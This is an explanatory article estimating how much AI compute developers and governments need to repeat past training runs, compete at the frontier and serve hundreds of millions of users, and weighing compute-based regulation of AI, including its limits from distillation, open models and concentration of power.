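A developer also has to weigh a big training run against other uses of its chips. At the start of 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You of Epoch AI said would have been "pretty irresponsible" in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. By the end of that year, OpenAI's fleet had grown so much that the same run would have taken about a sixth of it.

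The developer then has to serve the finished model. OpenAI had around one billion users and used about half of its compute for inference, or 870 H100e per million users. At that rate, serving 300 million users would take 260,000 H100e.

The compute needed to serve each user depends heavily on how long the requests are. Suppose each of those 300 million people gets ten answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, and that traffic in the busiest hours is twice the average. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can produce about 400,000 tokens per second from a trillion-parameter model when requests are short. At that rate, the service would need only 32,000 H100e. If every request contained 128,000 tokens of input, as some agents' requests do, it would need 1.3 million H100e.

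### Three thresholds

The calculations above suggest three thresholds for late 2026:

- **Repeat a past run:** 145,000 H100e for 100 days.
- **Compete at the frontier:** 1 million H100e for R&D.
- **Serve 300 million users:** 260,000 H100e for inference.

The second is the hardest to set. If training compute has kept growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 5× a year, a frontier run in mid-2026 was about five times the size of Grok 4's. One such run a year would require between 0.9 million and 2 million H100e for R&D, depending on which company's share from the table is used. OpenAI had roughly 0.9 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025. Anthropic had perhaps 0.7 million, based on Epoch AI figures that imply about 60% of its compute spending that year went to training its models. Both have grown since, so 1 million may be too low.

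The world has enough chips for many more companies to train and deploy frontier models. The roughly 26 million H100e running in mid-2026 could have supported about 180 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, or 20 developers that each competed at the frontier and served 300 million people. The actual number of such developers is much smaller because a few companies control most of the chips.

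A company can pass a threshold with chips it owns or rents. A government could also direct companies in its territory to pool their chips. The government rows in the table show only whether each country has enough chips, because laws on taking control of them differ between countries.

| Threshold | Route | Passes | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a past run | Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Tesla, G42, other neoclouds |
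| | Rental | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anyone with $0.5–1.6 billion and a willing supplier |
| | Government direction | United States, China | UAE, Malaysia, EU countries acting together |
| Compete at the frontier | Ownership | Google, Meta | SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon |
| | Rental | OpenAI, Anthropic | None known |
| | Government direction | United States | China |
| Serve 300 million users | Ownership | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX | Oracle, CoreWeave, Alibaba, ByteDance |
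| | Rental | OpenAI, Anthropic | Smaller developers |
| | Government direction | United States, China | UAE, Malaysia, EU countries acting together |

Repeating a past training run takes about three months, so the first row counts every chip a company owns, including those it rents out. The other two tasks go on for years. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out nearly all their chips, so they would have to break contracts to do either of these longer tasks.

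The same chips can be counted for two companies. If OpenAI repeated the Grok 4 training run on Oracle's chips, Oracle couldn't use them for its own run at the same time.

### The uncertain cases

SpaceX has about 1.75 million H100e at its two Memphis sites, but it has promised much of that to others. Anthropic's agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs, according to 新智元, and Google has agreed to rent another 110,000. If Anthropic's share consists of Colossus 1 and about 105,000 Blackwells, SpaceX keeps around 0.9 million H100e. The price Anthropic has agreed to pay implies a bigger share, which would leave SpaceX with closer to 0.6 million.

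SpaceX also shows that compute alone isn't enough. It owns the largest known AI data center, but Elon Musk admitted in November that Grok 4.8 wasn't as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SpaceX had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026 but hadn't by early December. Its engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting its training and inference software.

Microsoft and Amazon own more than enough chips to compete, but Epoch AI doesn't know how many they use for their own models. Meta's AI lab probably has enough too, since it had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site alone to reach that figure by October 2026.

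In China, Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e in early 2026, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 111 days. But when Cottier and Bye later surveyed Chinese hubs, they named only two sites likely to match Huawei's Horinger campus, and Zhangbei wasn't one of them. Horinger and Huawei's Wuhu campus will together have almost 160,000 H100e if Horinger's next building opens in December as expected. Huawei would have to train across two distant sites to use all of that compute on one model.

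If the Chinese government pooled every AI chip in the country, it might have about 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2026. This estimate adds the supply expected in 2026 to the 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025. That is enough to compete in theory, but the chips are a mixture of Ascends, H20s and smuggled Nvidia chips spread across many sites, and most are already being used for other work. If OpenAI quadruples its fleet in 2026, the whole pool would equal only about half of OpenAI's compute.

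Malaysia is a less obvious candidate. Epoch AI estimated that a campus in Nusajaya run by the data center company DayOne had 280,000 H100e in April 2026, more than any known site in China. The data doesn't identify the chips' owner or user. The same data lists G42 as the owner of Stargate UAE and OpenAI as its user. The site's 250,000 H100e aren't expected until December, so the UAE may not pass any of the thresholds yet.

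### How the thresholds move

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut the compute needed to match Grok 4 by an illustrative two-thirds each year, then two years later a developer could match it in 100 days with 16,000 H100e, fewer than JUPITER has.

Frontier training runs are growing 5× a year. At that rate, a 100-day run would go from 145,000 H100e in mid-2025 to 725,000 in mid-2026 and 3.6 million in mid-2027. The cost of training is rising more slowly, by 3.5× a year, because chips get cheaper. A run that cost $0.7 billion in 2025 would cost $2.5 billion in 2026 and $8.6 billion in 2027, so each year fewer companies could afford one.

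Training runs can't outgrow the world's supply of compute for long. A 100-day run of that size would have taken about 3% of the world's running compute in mid-2026. If runs grew 5× a year and the world's compute 2.6×, one run would need almost 40% of the total by mid-2030. Longer runs can't make up the difference, because on current trends they reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

The compute needed to serve users is falling for any fixed level of performance, but rising as people use more tokens. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a given level has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level. Meanwhile, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per second. All of Google's platforms, with their billions of users, handled only about 50 times as many. A company could soon serve an old chatbot to 300 million people with very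 few chips, but giving each of those people an agent would take a huge number of them.

### Regulating AI through compute

If only a few companies can train the most advanced models, a government can regulate those models by watching a few companies' chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost, for four reasons:

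- Large clusters are hard to hide.
- A supplier can deny someone access to chips.
- Regulators can count chips and measure their speed.
- A handful of companies make the chips and the tools for making them.

Governments could use this to learn who is training large models, to direct compute toward projects they favor, and to enforce rules by cutting off violators.

The counts of the largest sites support the argument. In Epoch AI's data, 16 sites had enough compute by the end of May 2026 to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days or less, few enough for a regulator to visit them all in a month. Six American companies owned 15 of them, and DayOne owned the other, in Malaysia.

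Denying access has worked less well, judging by the hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents that smugglers have probably taken into China. Counting chips is also much easier than finding out what they are used for. Developers had disclosed so little that when Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched leaderboards for ones that performed well enough to be candidates.

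The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, as the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risks. About 2,900 H100s can now reach it in 100 days, for around $14 million in rent. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Even if regulators raised the threshold tenfold, they would have to keep raising it to avoid covering more and more ordinary developers.

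Another approach is to limit a developer's total R&D compute instead of the size of each run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, considers such a cap as a way to slow research while companies continue to deploy AI, and argues that the US could accept one because it has about nine times as much compute as China. A cap would cover the experiments that a limit on single runs misses. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from inference on identical chips, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

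### Can developers get around a compute limit?

The most obvious way for developers with less compute to keep up is to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for the comparable o1. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that better methods usually help everyone. If a new algorithm doubles the value of each chip, a developer with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. Richer developers can also test more ideas, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute at larger scales.

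That reply works if the aim is to regulate whoever is most advanced. It doesn't help if the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because falling costs will eventually bring that ability within almost anyone's reach. Compute limits can then only delay its spread, and governments have to use the time to prepare.

Copying is harder to stop, because it can take so little compute that it would fall below any compute limit. A developer can train its model on another model's answers, a technique often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says MiniMax alone collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller, already trained model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three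 days on one server with eight H100s.

Distilled models aren't as good as the originals. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but not eliminate it. Developers can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private or restricting who uses them. Parrack worries more about theft of the models themselves, which could suddenly erase a country's lead.

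Open models raise a similar problem, since Epoch AI expects them to match any new ability within a year and nobody can recall a downloaded model. Regulating compute could still help if the developer's government requires tests before release, because somebody has to train the open model first, usually on a large cluster. Compute also limits how many copies people can run after the release, which matters much more for harms that depend on scale, such as millions of automated scams, than for harms that one copy can cause.

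### Who controls the controller?

Compute regulation could also concentrate power further. A government that can cut off a dangerous developer's access to compute can do the same to a critic or an opposition party. A detailed register of who uses which chips would help the government spy on companies and citizens. Large developers might support strict licensing because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

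To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small clusters, protecting users' privacy, reviewing the rules regularly and giving companies a way to appeal. These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures willing to overrule the government, which many countries don't have.

Supporters can also point out that a few companies already decide who gets chips, with little public oversight. That is a good argument for supervising those companies, but a weaker one for letting the government decide who may use their chips. A regulator can require the largest developers to report their training runs and test their models without having any power to choose their customers. A rule that applied only above 1 million H100e of R&D compute would cover between four and seven companies today, and no university or start-up would have to comply.
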